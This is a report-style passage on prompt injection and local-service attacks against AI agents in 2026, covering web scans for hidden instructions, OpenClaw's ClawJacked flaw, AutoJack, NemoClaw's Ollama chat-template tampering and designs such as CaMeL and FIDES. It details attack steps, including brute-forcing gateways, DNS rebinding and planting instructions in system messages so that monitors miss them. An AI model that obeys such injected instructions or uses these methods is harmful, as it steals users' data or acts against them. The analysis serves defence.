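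Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. It reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, although Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 came out in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews its system card.

#### Comparing companies

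Other companies publish much less, so their agents are hard to compare. VentureBeat found in June 2026 that Anthropic reported injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, including the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for known attacks through connectors. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks.

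The Gray Swan comparison partly fills the gap. However, Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because such models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. This exclusion is reasonable, but it means the chart doesn't cover every model a customer might consider.

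More independent testing would help, particularly if it changes one condition at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method for such testing that uses an adaptive attacker and is based on a study of 14 models. The eBay experiment is still useful because it recorded where the agent's requests went, which can reveal a leak even if the agent's answer looks normal. Testers could apply the same measure to the newest models.

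### Hidden instructions on real websites

Laboratory tests can't show whether anyone is using these attacks. On 23 April 2026, Google published the results of a search for them on the public web. Its threat intelligence teams used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly web snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages.

The teams first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote such phrases as examples. The teams then used Google's Gemini model to check whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and people reviewed the remaining matches.

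Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add context to summaries or recommend their business over others, and some wanted to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A few pages contained commands that would have deleted the files on a user's machine, though Google thought they were unlikely to work.

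Google found only a small number of instructions meant to steal data, and these were crude. Its example was a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give page counts, so this could be a modest increase from a very low base.

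Other researchers found more organisation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), also from April, reports confirmed cases of injected instructions on thousands of pages and hosts. Most came from a fairly small set of templates, with many rare variants. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

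Shared templates may come from marketing software as well as from criminals. Google found one elaborate instruction that a search-marketing tool seemed to have generated automatically, and such a tool could put the same text on thousands of its customers' sites. The number of pages with hidden instructions is therefore a poor guide to the number designed to steal something.

Later reports describe attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino (2026), *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools to target agents.

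These observations are all of attempts or preparations, not confirmed thefts. A scan of web pages can find an instruction but cannot show whether an agent read it, obeyed it or had anything worth stealing. Evidence of a theft would be in the logs of the agent or the attacker's server.

The scans also don't cover many places where an attack could be. Google's archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. The attacks on ChatGPT's Deep Research and on Superhuman started with emails, which no web crawler reads. Paul's fake coffee shop would have shown an ordinary crawler a harmless page.

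Victims may not notice a theft either, because the agent's answer can look normal. A lack of reported thefts is therefore only weak evidence that few have happened. The companies that run agents can find out more easily, because they can check which addresses their agents requested and what those addresses contained.

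## Web pages taking over OpenClaw, and the browsers' response, 2025 to 2026

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a web page could take control of OpenClaw's local service. OpenClaw's Telegram link previews also leaked data. An attacker who controls the local service doesn't need prompt injection, because the agent is designed to follow instructions from that service. A model's resistance to instructions hidden in web pages therefore doesn't prevent this attack.

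OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging apps, calendars, files and programming tools. It can then send messages, run commands and search the web by itself. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) reports that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in January 2026. In five days, OpenClaw's stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of interest, rose from 9,000 to over 100,000. Steinberger had joined OpenAI by mid-February.

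### What the gateway controls

OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a WebSocket server that by default accepts connections only from localhost. The user's dashboard, the command-line tool and the phone apps all connect to it. The gateway manages conversations with the model and stores the settings, including API keys for AI providers and messaging services. Other devices can connect as "nodes" and provide abilities such as running commands, taking screenshots or reading contacts.

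An intruder with full access to the gateway can read past conversations and give the agent new instructions. If the user has connected Slack, the intruder can tell the agent to search old messages for passwords. The gateway hides stored keys when it sends out its configuration, but an intruder can still change the configuration, for example to switch to another AI provider. Each node has a security policy that limits which commands it will run, but the intruder can edit the approval rules through the gateway.

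The intruder can schedule recurring tasks or rewrite the files that hold the agent's memory, and these changes would remain after the user closes the hostile page. Oasis considers the result equivalent to a full compromise of the workstation for a developer with typical connections.

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, also investigated OpenClaw and reached a similar view. It thought the most dangerous attacks might be "high-level abuses of trust, configuration, and autonomy" that turn the product's features against its user.

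### ClawJacked

Oasis named its attack ClawJacked and published it on 26 February 2026. Luz, the company's research lead, attributes it to three weaknesses in how the gateway treated local connections. The user only had to open a malicious page while OpenClaw was running with a password.

Like any WebSocket server, the gateway had to check the Origin header itself. It did so only for the dashboard and the web chat, which run in a browser. Its developers considered the check unnecessary for the command-line tool and the phone apps, which don't. But the gateway accepted whatever type a client declared when it connected, so a web page could claim to be the command-line tool. The gateway would then ignore the page's true origin, which the browser still sent.

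The page still needed the password. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute and imposed a five-minute lockout on anyone who exceeded that. Trying 10,000 passwords within the limit would have taken almost 17 hours, far longer than most people keep a page open. But the gateway didn't apply the limit to connections from localhost or log their failed attempts.

Luz measured more than 300 password guesses a second from a script in a browser, even though each guess required a new connection and a cryptographic signature. At that rate, trying 10,000 passwords takes about half a minute, and trying 100,000 takes five to six minutes.

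When an unfamiliar device connects to the gateway, the user normally has to approve it. The gateway skipped this step for local connections, which it recognised by their IP address. A web page open in the user's browser also connects from that address, so the gateway registered the attacker's page as a trusted device without telling the user.

Oasis tested the whole sequence from an unrelated website. Its script guessed the password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent, while the user saw nothing unusual.

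At this speed, the attack works on passwords that are likely to appear in a list, as many human-chosen ones are. Luz overstates this by writing that a human-chosen password "does not stand a chance", since trying every eight-character combination of lower-case letters and digits at 300 a second would take nearly 300 years. The attack doesn't work on OpenClaw's other login method, a long random token, which OpenClaw's documentation now recommends for most setups.

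OpenClaw's own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional" because the attacker has to guess the password. Oasis's post emphasises that any website could carry out the attack with no user interaction. Both descriptions are fair, but the post's opening doesn't mention that users with a token were safe from the attack.

OSV rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.5 out of 10 under one version of the standard scoring system and 5.7 under a newer one, while VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) gives 7.5 under both. The lower score is based on the assumptions that the attack is local and that the attacker already has some privileges on the machine. This is the same mistake as the gateway's, since the attacker is a remote website with no privileges.

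### The fix

OpenClaw's developers, mostly volunteers, released a fix in version 2026.2.25 less than 24 hours after receiving the report. The gateway now checks the origin of every direct connection from a browser and limits password guesses from browsers, even on localhost. It also no longer silently approves browser connections, except those from the dashboard.

After the update, web pages no longer get the special treatment that OpenClaw gives local connections, but other programs already running on the computer still do. OpenClaw's documentation still says the gateway can automatically approve direct connections from the same machine, for convenience.

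The update also kept an exception for gateways behind a "trusted proxy", a separate server that handles logins. About two weeks later, version 2026.3.11 fixed a flaw that let web pages hijack WebSocket connections in trusted-proxy mode, according to the unofficial tracker OpenClaw Watch (2026).

### Two other OpenClaw flaws

ClawJacked was the third flaw in about four weeks that let a website attack OpenClaw through the user's browser. The first, CVE-2026-25253, was in the dashboard. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the dashboard accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address automatically and sent the user's stored token. An attacker could steal the token by putting the address of their own server in the link.

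A long random token gave no protection against this attack, because the attacker received the token and didn't need to guess it. With the token, the attacker could change the gateway's settings and run commands. The attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because it went through the victim's browser. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports a severity score of 8.8 for the bug and a fix in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January.

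The second flaw, CVE-2026-26317, was in the local service through which OpenClaw operates a web browser. The service accepted ordinary requests from any website without checking their origin, which allowed cross-site request forgery. According to Rapid7, a hostile page could open tabs, start or stop the browser and change its cookies. The flaw's severity score of 7.1 is based on an attacker being able to alter things but not read them. Version 2026.2.14 began refusing requests whose headers show that they come from another site.

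Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Could Let Websites Hijack AI Agents* gives ClawJacked the number CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to the dashboard flaw. The correct number, CVE-2026-32025, did not appear until 19 March, three weeks after Oasis's report. A reader misled by the article might install only the fix for CVE-2026-25253 and remain exposed to both later flaws.

### Whether anyone used ClawJacked

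An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents*, states that attackers exploited ClawJacked "in the wild" and that documented malware campaigns use it. The entry is labeled "AI generated", and its text cites no evidence for either statement.

The original sources don't support the claim that attackers exploited the OpenClaw flaw. Oasis describes only its own demonstration, and OpenClaw's advisory mentions no attacks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation on 20 March, in an assessment included in VulnCheck's record. The Hacker News (2026) and SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* both say that the flaw "could have allowed" an attack.

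The AI-written summary may have mixed up two stories. Earlier that February, researchers had found more than 1,000 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's community marketplace, some of which installed software that steals passwords and other data. Oasis's post mentions these plugins shortly before introducing ClawJacked, mainly to distinguish them from Oasis's own discovery.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) records CISA's 3 February assessment of the dashboard flaw, which noted a proof of concept but no active exploitation. Both assessments were made within weeks of disclosure, so they can't rule out later attacks on people who hadn't updated. A victim of ClawJacked would also have had trouble finding the failed guesses, because the gateway didn't log them. The OECD entry is not evidence that any attacks happened, though some may have.

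### Local Network Access

OpenClaw could fix its own gateway, but browsers still let websites contact other programs on the user's machine. Google had tried to restrict this with Private Network Access, which required the local device or program to agree to a request from a public site. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026) says the system caused compatibility problems. It also offered no protection when the website and the local program were working together.

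That second weakness became important in June 2025, when researchers revealed that Meta and Yandex had used localhost to track hundreds of millions of Android users. Scripts on websites passed identifiers to the companies' apps on the same phone, and the apps could link a person's browsing to a lasting advertising profile. Both companies soon stopped. Google was already working on a replacement called Local Network Access, which asks the user for permission. Van Ieperen thinks the revelation sped up its adoption.

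Chrome sorts every IP address into one of three groups. Loopback addresses, such as 127.0.0.1, refer to the computer the browser is running on. Local addresses, such as 192.168.1.1, work only within one network and often belong to routers or printers. All other addresses are public. Chrome asks for permission when a public site sends a request to a local or loopback address, or when a site on the local network sends one to a loopback address. It doesn't ask about requests in the opposite direction, such as a local page loading a picture from the public web.

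The specification treats 0.0.0.0 as a loopback address, which closes the gap that Oligo publicised in 2024. Chrome also checks the IP address that a domain name resolves to, so an attacker can't get around this by pointing a domain at 127.0.0.1. Van Ieperen concludes that the permission effectively counters traditional DNS rebinding.

According to Chromium's launch notice, the browser silently rejects local requests from sites loaded without HTTPS, so these sites can't ask users for permission. This also hinders rebinding, because rebinding pages usually load without HTTPS to match the local services they target.

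Since version 145, Chrome has had separate permissions for other devices on the network and for programs on the user's own computer. A user might reasonably let a video site look for a television but not contact an agent's gateway. Thompson, one of the Chrome developers behind the change, notes that Firefox also has separate prompts for the two.

#### The delay for WebSockets

Chrome 142 introduced the permission in October 2025. Winaero (2025) reported that it covered downloaded resources, embedded pages and requests that scripts make with `fetch()`. It did not cover WebSockets, a gap that Google (2025) had listed as a known limitation in June.

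Google planned to add WebSockets in Chrome 144 but postponed this to version 147. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* attributes the delay to "holidays and enterprise concerns". Version 144 was already out when Oasis published its attack in February 2026, so up-to-date Chrome users would have seen a warning under the original schedule. Luz reported that pages in Chrome, Edge and most installations of Firefox could still contact the gateway without any prompt.

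The Chrome team tested the WebSocket restriction on half of its beta users and approved it in March, according to Chromium (2026). Chrome 147 applied the restriction to all users in April.

#### What the prompt would have changed

With this restriction, Chrome would have stopped the ClawJacked page before its first password guess and asked the user whether the site could connect. Refusing would have ended the attack, but if the user clicked Allow, the page could have guessed as fast as before, because the permission doesn't limit what an approved site sends.

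Chrome's permission prompt had covered the ordinary kind of request behind CVE-2026-26317 since October 2025, so Chrome users had some protection when OpenClaw fixed that flaw. The prompt would have been less useful against CVE-2026-25253, in which the dashboard, a local page, sent a token to a public server. Chrome doesn't restrict requests in that direction. The prompt could have appeared only at the next step, when the attacker tried to use the token through the victim's browser.

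### Limits of asking the user

The prompt works only if the user recognises a request that makes no sense. Reviewers from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group doubted that it could obtain meaningful consent, though some members disagreed. Thompson replied that the Chrome team hoped to improve the prompts by watching how often people accept them.

People will see the local-access prompt on many harmless sites. Van Ieperen visited 45,000 popular websites and found that most of their local requests came from bot-detection scripts, developers' mistakes or attempts to reach a program belonging to the site. The bot-detection scripts ran on the sites of McGill University and the engineering association IEEE, among others. Visitors to those two sites have no obvious reason to expect the prompt. Van Ieperen warns that such prompts could teach people to accept them all.

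Chromium's usage data suggests the same problem. Roughly 0.1% of page loads involve a WebSocket connection to a local address, and Chromium's developers think fraud-detection scripts inflate the figure. Attacks are probably far rarer than that, so a user who always clicks Allow will rarely be allowing an attack. Sites could reduce the confusion by checking whether they have permission and explaining the prompt before it appears, but none of the 45,000 did.

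Some products can't work without local access. WICG's draft specification, *Local Network Access*, gives the example of a company login page that contacts a security program on the employee's computer. Topedia's *Chromium 141 is coming, SharePoint admins should act before October 2025* (2025) warned that Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint would trigger the prompt.

Companies can approve sites in advance so that employees don't see the permission prompt. Chrome also lets administrators approve every site with a single setting, which restores the old behaviour. That avoids calls to the help desk but removes the protection for employees who run an unpatched agent. Approving only the few sites that need access would take more work but keep most of the protection.

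The browsers' checks were still incomplete after April. In February, Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) had announced a plan to cover WebTransport, a newer alternative to WebSockets. Developers had also written a check for WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls, but Google had apparently not launched it. These two gaps matter less for OpenClaw than for other programs because its gateway is a WebSocket server.

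Chrome 154, due in September, closes another gap, this one in Background Fetch, a feature for downloading large files while the user does something else. According to Chrome Platform Status, sites could have used Background Fetch to avoid the permission. Pages that apps display through Android's WebView component remain exempt, because apps can't yet grant new kinds of permission through WebView.

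The check can also have bugs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026) records a flaw that let a crafted page bypass some of the check's restrictions in Chromium before version 147. Van Ieperen found another bypass, which lets a page send a short identifier to a cooperating program on the same device before the browser asks for permission. This could be used for tracking like Meta's and Yandex's, but not for ClawJacked, because it sends data in only one direction and only to a program that is waiting for it.

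### Where the browsers stand in late 2026

| Browser | Ordinary requests to local programs | WebSockets to local programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Asks since version 142 (October 2025) | Asks since version 147 (April 2026) |
| Edge | Asks since version 143 (December 2025) | Probably asks since version 147 |
| Firefox | Asks by default since version 153 (July 2026) | Asks since version 154 (August 2026) |
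| Safari | No permission prompt as of August 2026 | No prompt, but blocks unencrypted WebSockets from HTTPS pages |

Microsoft Edge is based on Chromium, and Luz found that it behaved exactly as Chrome did. Topedia expected Microsoft to release Edge 143 in early December 2025. Edge 147 should include the WebSocket restriction, but administrators would do well to confirm this on their own machines.

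Mozilla introduced the restrictions more slowly, starting in January 2026 with users who had set Firefox's tracking protection to "Strict". In April, the release notes for version 150 announced the restrictions for everyone, but Mozilla removed that line within about a day (LWN, 2026). It then rolled them out gradually on desktop from version 151. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) list them as on by default for all users in version 153, released on 21 July.

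Luz wrote in February that Firefox's checks included WebSockets, but Mozilla (2026) presented WebSocket checks as new in version 154. That version was released on 18 August, according to MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026). CyberInsider reports that users can allow or block a site temporarily, or have Firefox remember their choice.

In February, Safari was the only major browser that blocked ClawJacked, even though it has no permission prompt. It treats an unencrypted WebSocket from an HTTPS page as "mixed content", which browsers generally refuse because it weakens an encrypted page. Unlike Safari, Chrome and Firefox exempt loopback addresses. However, the rule applies only to pages loaded over HTTPS, and it is meant to protect encryption, not local programs.

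Apple has said it intends to support Local Network Access. In January 2023, Reno (2023) opened a tracking entry for the work, *Implement Local Network Access*, in WebKit, Safari's engine. WebKit engineers were still writing the central check in July 2026. The test version refuses any request that would need a permission prompt, because no prompt exists yet (Gower, 2026, *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*).

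## When checks for local connections failed again, June to August 2026

Current versions of Chrome and Firefox ask the user before a website contacts a program on the same machine, but when an agent is browsing, there may be nobody to answer. In June, Microsoft (2026) published an attack called AutoJack that began when an agent opened a hostile page in its own browser. In August, Oasis Security, which found ClawJacked, showed that a web page could alter the model behind an agent because NVIDIA's setup software had switched off the check that should have prevented this.

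### AutoJack

AutoGen is Microsoft Research's framework for building systems of several agents. AutoGen Studio is an open-source interface that developers use to combine these agents, attach tools such as MCP servers, and run quick experiments. Like MCP Inspector, AutoGen Studio has to start some MCP servers on the developer's machine, so its development version had a WebSocket that accepted a command and ran it.

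For its demonstration, Microsoft built a small agent that summarised web pages. The user entered an address, and the agent opened the page in a headless browser. When the researchers entered the address of a hostile page, a script in that page connected to AutoGen Studio and made it open the Windows calculator, which appeared within seconds. AutoGen Studio ran the calculator with the developer's privileges, and would have run a harmful program the same way.

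The model only had to open the page for the browser to run the script. It did not have to obey anything written there. An attacker could use prompt injection to send the agent to the page, or just get the user to ask for a summary of it. Microsoft says its filter for injected prompts may catch an instruction that leads the agent to the page, but does not stop the script once the page has loaded.

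### Three faults and two fixes

AutoGen Studio accepted WebSocket connections only from pages whose origin was localhost or 127.0.0.1. Microsoft counts this check as the first fault because, it says, a browser run by a local agent passes it.

The second fault was in the login. Developers could choose among three login services, but the component that enforced the login skipped WebSocket routes. It couldn't check a WebSocket connection the way it checked an ordinary request, so each WebSocket route was meant to do its own check, but the MCP route didn't. Turning on the login therefore protected AutoGen Studio's ordinary requests but left open the route that could run programs.

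Third, AutoGen Studio took the command from the address used to open the connection. It had no list of permitted programs, so a page could name any program on the computer as the "MCP server" to start.

The maintainers first moved the command out of that address. The user's software now sends the command in a separate request, and AutoGen Studio stores it under a random identifier. The WebSocket accepts only these identifiers, each of which works once. A page can no longer open the connection and supply a command in the same step.

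The maintainers also put the MCP routes, including the one that stores commands, behind the normal login, so a page without the developer's credentials can't use them. AutoGen Studio can also run with the login turned off, in which case only the first change protects these routes.

Microsoft recommends that developers restrict which programs can run as MCP servers, but the changes it lists for AutoGen Studio include neither such a restriction nor a change to the origin check.

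### The unexplained origin check

A browser takes the Origin header from the page's address, regardless of which machine it runs on. Microsoft acknowledges this for a person's browser, saying that if a developer opened the hostile site in an ordinary tab, the browser would send that site's origin and AutoGen Studio would refuse the connection.

A headless browser normally follows the same rule, but Microsoft describes a different result. It says that a script's origin in the agent's browser is "whatever the agent navigated to", but also that the connection's origin is on the list of permitted origins. These statements conflict, because the agent had navigated to the attacker's site, which was not on that list.

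Microsoft's demonstration shows that the connection succeeded, but the published account doesn't make clear why. Microsoft calls it a local proof of concept on a single workstation. It doesn't report which Origin header AutoGen Studio received, and gives only a placeholder domain for the hostile page. It also classifies the fault as missing origin validation, although it describes a check that was present. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the explanation without resolving this conflict, and Microsoft had not changed it by 19 August.

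Developers of other agents can't conclude from Microsoft's evidence that an Origin check is useless against a page in an agent's browser. Microsoft also mentions tools that run code for the agent. An Origin check is useless against that code, which can connect to a local service without a browser and put any value in the header.

Microsoft also says that anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity". Connections made by a page the agent loads do come from the local address, but so do those made by a page in a person's browser, as ClawJacked had shown. An agent makes the attack easier mainly because strangers can influence which pages it opens, and it may open them while its user is away.

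Chrome's Local Network Access permission, which by then covered WebSockets, might have interrupted the attack. Microsoft demonstrated the attack in headless Chromium but doesn't mention this permission, give the browser's version number, or say how the browser was set to handle permissions.

### Whether the code reached a published package

Microsoft says the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python packages. It checked version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, and found no MCP route in any of the package's 55 Python files.

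The Hacker News agreed about that version but also downloaded two pre-releases from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Both contained the MCP route, took the command from the request and did not authenticate the caller.

pepy.tech's *autogenstudio*, a page of PyPI download statistics, lists 0.4.3.dev2 as the latest version and dates it to 23 July 2025, almost eleven months before Microsoft's announcement. The page doesn't show what code the pre-release contained, so the finding about its code depends on The Hacker News's inspection.

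Microsoft's account is also inconsistent. It says that "the version on PyPI" exempted MCP routes from the login, but Microsoft found no mention of those routes when it searched the stable package. Its claim holds for the stable release but, on this evidence, not for everything on PyPI.

Probably few people were affected. Python's installer fetches a pre-release only if the user asks for one. According to pepy.tech, neither pre-release was among the eight most downloaded versions in the latest quarter, so each had at most about 1,700 downloads, including automated ones. Developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its source code on GitHub before the fix were also exposed.

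The fix dates from 11 March 2026, according to Morph, which mirrors the project's change history. In June, The Hacker News found that the fix was still available only as source code on GitHub, and that the maintainers had not withdrawn either pre-release. People who had installed one could not get the fix through a normal package update. The mirror lists no changes to AutoGen between 4 October 2025 and 11 March 2026.

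Microsoft reported no real attacks. It suggests that anyone who ran a vulnerable copy look for command shells and other unexpected programs that AutoGen Studio had started. If there are any, the owner should treat the machine as possibly compromised and replace the passwords and keys stored on it.

### How NemoClaw switched off Ollama's check

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw. It puts the agent in a sandbox called OpenShell, which limits the files, network connections and processes the agent can use. Users can run the agent's model on their own hardware through Ollama, so that code and prompts don't have to go to a cloud company.

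In *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, Itach and Luz (2026) describe a flaw in how the sandbox connects to Ollama. The sandbox runs inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own network settings, so the agent can't reach a server that listens only on the host computer's 127.0.0.1, as Ollama does by default.

NemoClaw solved this by making Ollama listen on all the computer's network interfaces. During installation, it displayed a message that it was using Ollama on localhost. Ollama did answer there, but users could easily take the message to mean that nothing else could connect.

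The change also weakened Ollama's own defences. Ollama's API has no login and relies on checks of the Origin and Host headers. The Host check stops DNS rebinding, which NCC Group had used against Ollama in 2024. But Ollama makes this check only when it is listening on a loopback address, possibly because people would reach a server open to other machines under many different names. NemoClaw's setting therefore turned the check off.

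DNS rebinding could then bypass the Origin check too. Ollama accepts a request as same-origin if its Origin and Host headers match, and after rebinding, both contain the attacker's domain.

As in 2024, the page could now call the whole API. It could run or delete models, read their system prompts and get the computer's name. Another device on the same network could do all this without DNS rebinding, because Ollama was also listening on that network.

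In 2024, NCC Group used DNS rebinding against a local model server without a login, but SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) quotes Randolph Barr, a security executive at Cequence Security, as calling this the new part of the NemoClaw attack. The newer parts were how the protection was lost and what the researchers did with their access.

### Tampering with the chat template

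An agent sends Ollama a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. Ollama joins them into a single text, which the model takes as input. Every time it runs the model, Ollama follows the rules in a chat template, stored with the model, for joining the messages and marking where each begins and who wrote it.

Itach and Luz first considered adding a hidden system prompt to the model. This works against someone who uses Ollama directly, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the stored one. They instead changed the template to add their instruction to every system message, including OpenClaw's.

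They tested this by giving the agent the same simple request before and after opening the hostile page. The second reply contained a marker that the hidden instruction had called for. The page had not touched the agent or its sandbox.

The change lasts because the template is part of the stored model. A new conversation clears the earlier messages, but Ollama still applies the altered template to new ones. The same happens in any other program that uses that copy of the model.

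Template tampering also has advantages for the attacker over ordinary prompt injection. Developers train models to give little authority to text from web pages and the most authority to the system message. A tampered template puts the attacker's text inside the system message, so this training is unlikely to help. Software that scans fetched pages won't find the instruction either, because it isn't in them.

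A user has little reason to suspect anything, because the model's name and size look the same as before and the agent's records contain the messages it sent but not the text the template added later. Luz told SiliconANGLE that the change is "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see".

That overstates how hard an altered template is to detect. An administrator can read it through Ollama's API, just as the attack reads the original. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) recommends keeping known-good copies of templates, which would make an addition easy to find, but in practice hardly anyone checks.

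Itach and Luz warn that an attacker could make the agent write insecure code, keep quiet about security problems or recommend malicious packages. They demonstrated only that the model followed a harmless instruction, and they don't report how often it would follow a damaging one.

The sandbox would still limit what a hijacked agent could do to the user's computer, but it would not stop the agent from misusing a code repository or cloud account that the user had connected. Oasis sells products for controlling what software can access, so it has a commercial reason to stress this. But no sandbox can remove the agent's access to the repository or account without making the agent less useful.

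### What NVIDIA fixed

NVIDIA patched the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, on 25 August 2026, the day Itach and Luz published their findings. According to eSecurity Planet, the company's bulletin covers NemoClaw for Linux and lists versions up to and including 0.0.25 as affected, but also associates the fix with version 0.0.25. Administrators therefore can't rely on the version number and should check their copy for the code change NVIDIA names, f06796ff3.

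The published fix is for Linux only. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes NemoClaw as starting Ollama on a Windows host, which doesn't match NVIDIA's description. Itach and Luz don't say which operating system they used, so it is unclear whether any Windows installations were affected.

It is also unclear exactly how the new version connects the sandbox to Ollama. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that NemoClaw now refuses to use an Ollama server that listens beyond loopback, but only on "covered topologies". The article doesn't specify which setups those are.

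NVIDIA's severity score of 8.1 is for a different attack from the one Oasis demonstrated. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) shows that NVIDIA based the score on an attacker on the same local network who needs no help from the user and cannot alter anything. Oasis's attacker could be anywhere on the internet, needed the user to open a page, and altered the model. Changing only those three entries raises the score to 8.8.

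The official description also leaves out tampering. It mentions information disclosure and denial of service, so an administrator who reads only that has no reason to inspect the templates. This omission could matter because closing the network route does not restore a template that someone has already changed. Anyone who ran an affected version should update and also compare the template with a clean copy.

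NSFOCUS knew of no real attacks when the flaw became public. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65105* includes an automated forecast of about a 0.3% chance of exploitation. Neither rules out an earlier attack, and an altered template would be easy to miss.

### Whether browsers would have stopped it

Itach and Luz say they opened the page in "a browser" but don't give its name or version, or mention Local Network Access.

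In theory, an up-to-date version of Chrome should have blocked the attack, since its check is designed to catch DNS rebinding. It would have done so without showing a permission prompt, because the attacker's page had to load without HTTPS. Firefox's restrictions were also on by default by then. Safari has no permission prompt, but it doesn't run on Linux.

The NemoClaw attack should therefore work only on people with older browsers and employees whose company has switched the check off. This is inferred from how browsers are supposed to behave, and nobody appears to have published a test of the attack against a current version. The researchers may have used a browser without the check, or found that the check didn't work. The check also wouldn't stop another device on the same network from connecting to Ollama directly.

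### How the two cases differ

AutoJack needed an agent to visit the hostile page, while the NemoClaw attack needed only a person with a browser. The usual advice to avoid suspicious websites might help that person a little, but it helps much less with an agent whose job is to open and summarise whatever addresses it receives.

AutoGen Studio's three faults were all in one program, and its maintainers could correct them together, while NemoClaw's flaw came from the combination of two programs. Ollama's default settings protected it from DNS rebinding, but NemoClaw needed a different setting for a sensible reason. A security test of Ollama alone, as most people install it, would have found the Host check working.

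NVIDIA's patch fixes NemoClaw, but other software can start Ollama with the same setting. Itach and Luz mention no change to Ollama itself, so those installations would presumably also lose the Host check. Hogue-Spears advises keeping Ollama on loopback, putting a proxy that requires a login in front of it, and checking the Host header against an allowlist.

A login on the exposed connection would have stopped both pages even though the header checks failed. AutoGen Studio's login did not cover the MCP route, and Ollama's API had no login. Developers can also remove a risky connection. According to OSV, the MCP Python toolkit's maintainers removed the old WebSocket option, which had lacked both header checks, in version 2.

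A login offers less protection when the agent has the password, because an attacker can manipulate the agent into using it. Microsoft therefore also advises developers to separate a browsing agent from the services it could misuse, by running it under a different user account or in its own container or virtual machine.

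## Designs that limit what a manipulated agent can do, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft advises keeping a browsing agent away from services it could misuse, on the assumption that someone will eventually manipulate the agent. Several research groups and companies have built defences on the same assumption. These defences restrict where an agent's data can go, what its tools can reach and who can call those tools, and they prompt the user before risky actions.

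### Tracking where data came from

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presents CaMeL, which builds on this split. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables.

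A hostile page can't add steps to a program that already exists, but it could still corrupt the data that a step uses, such as the address an email goes to. CaMeL therefore tags every value and checks the tags against a policy each time the program calls a tool, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time and gives all data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When data is combined, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If Ann, Bob and Cal may read one file and Bob, Cal and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cal may read a text based on both.

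FIDES checks these labels against two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. It may send data to a destination only if everyone who can see that destination is allowed to read the data.

#### A request to summarise a page

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and send the summary to a colleague, Dana. If the page contains a hidden instruction to look up the user's private notes and put them in a web address, an ordinary agent may obey it.

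With FIDES, the planning model requests the page, but the software stores the untrusted text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The planning model then calls a quarantined model to summarise the text. The quarantined model receives the hidden instruction but can't look up notes or open an address. Its summary goes into a second variable, also labelled untrusted.

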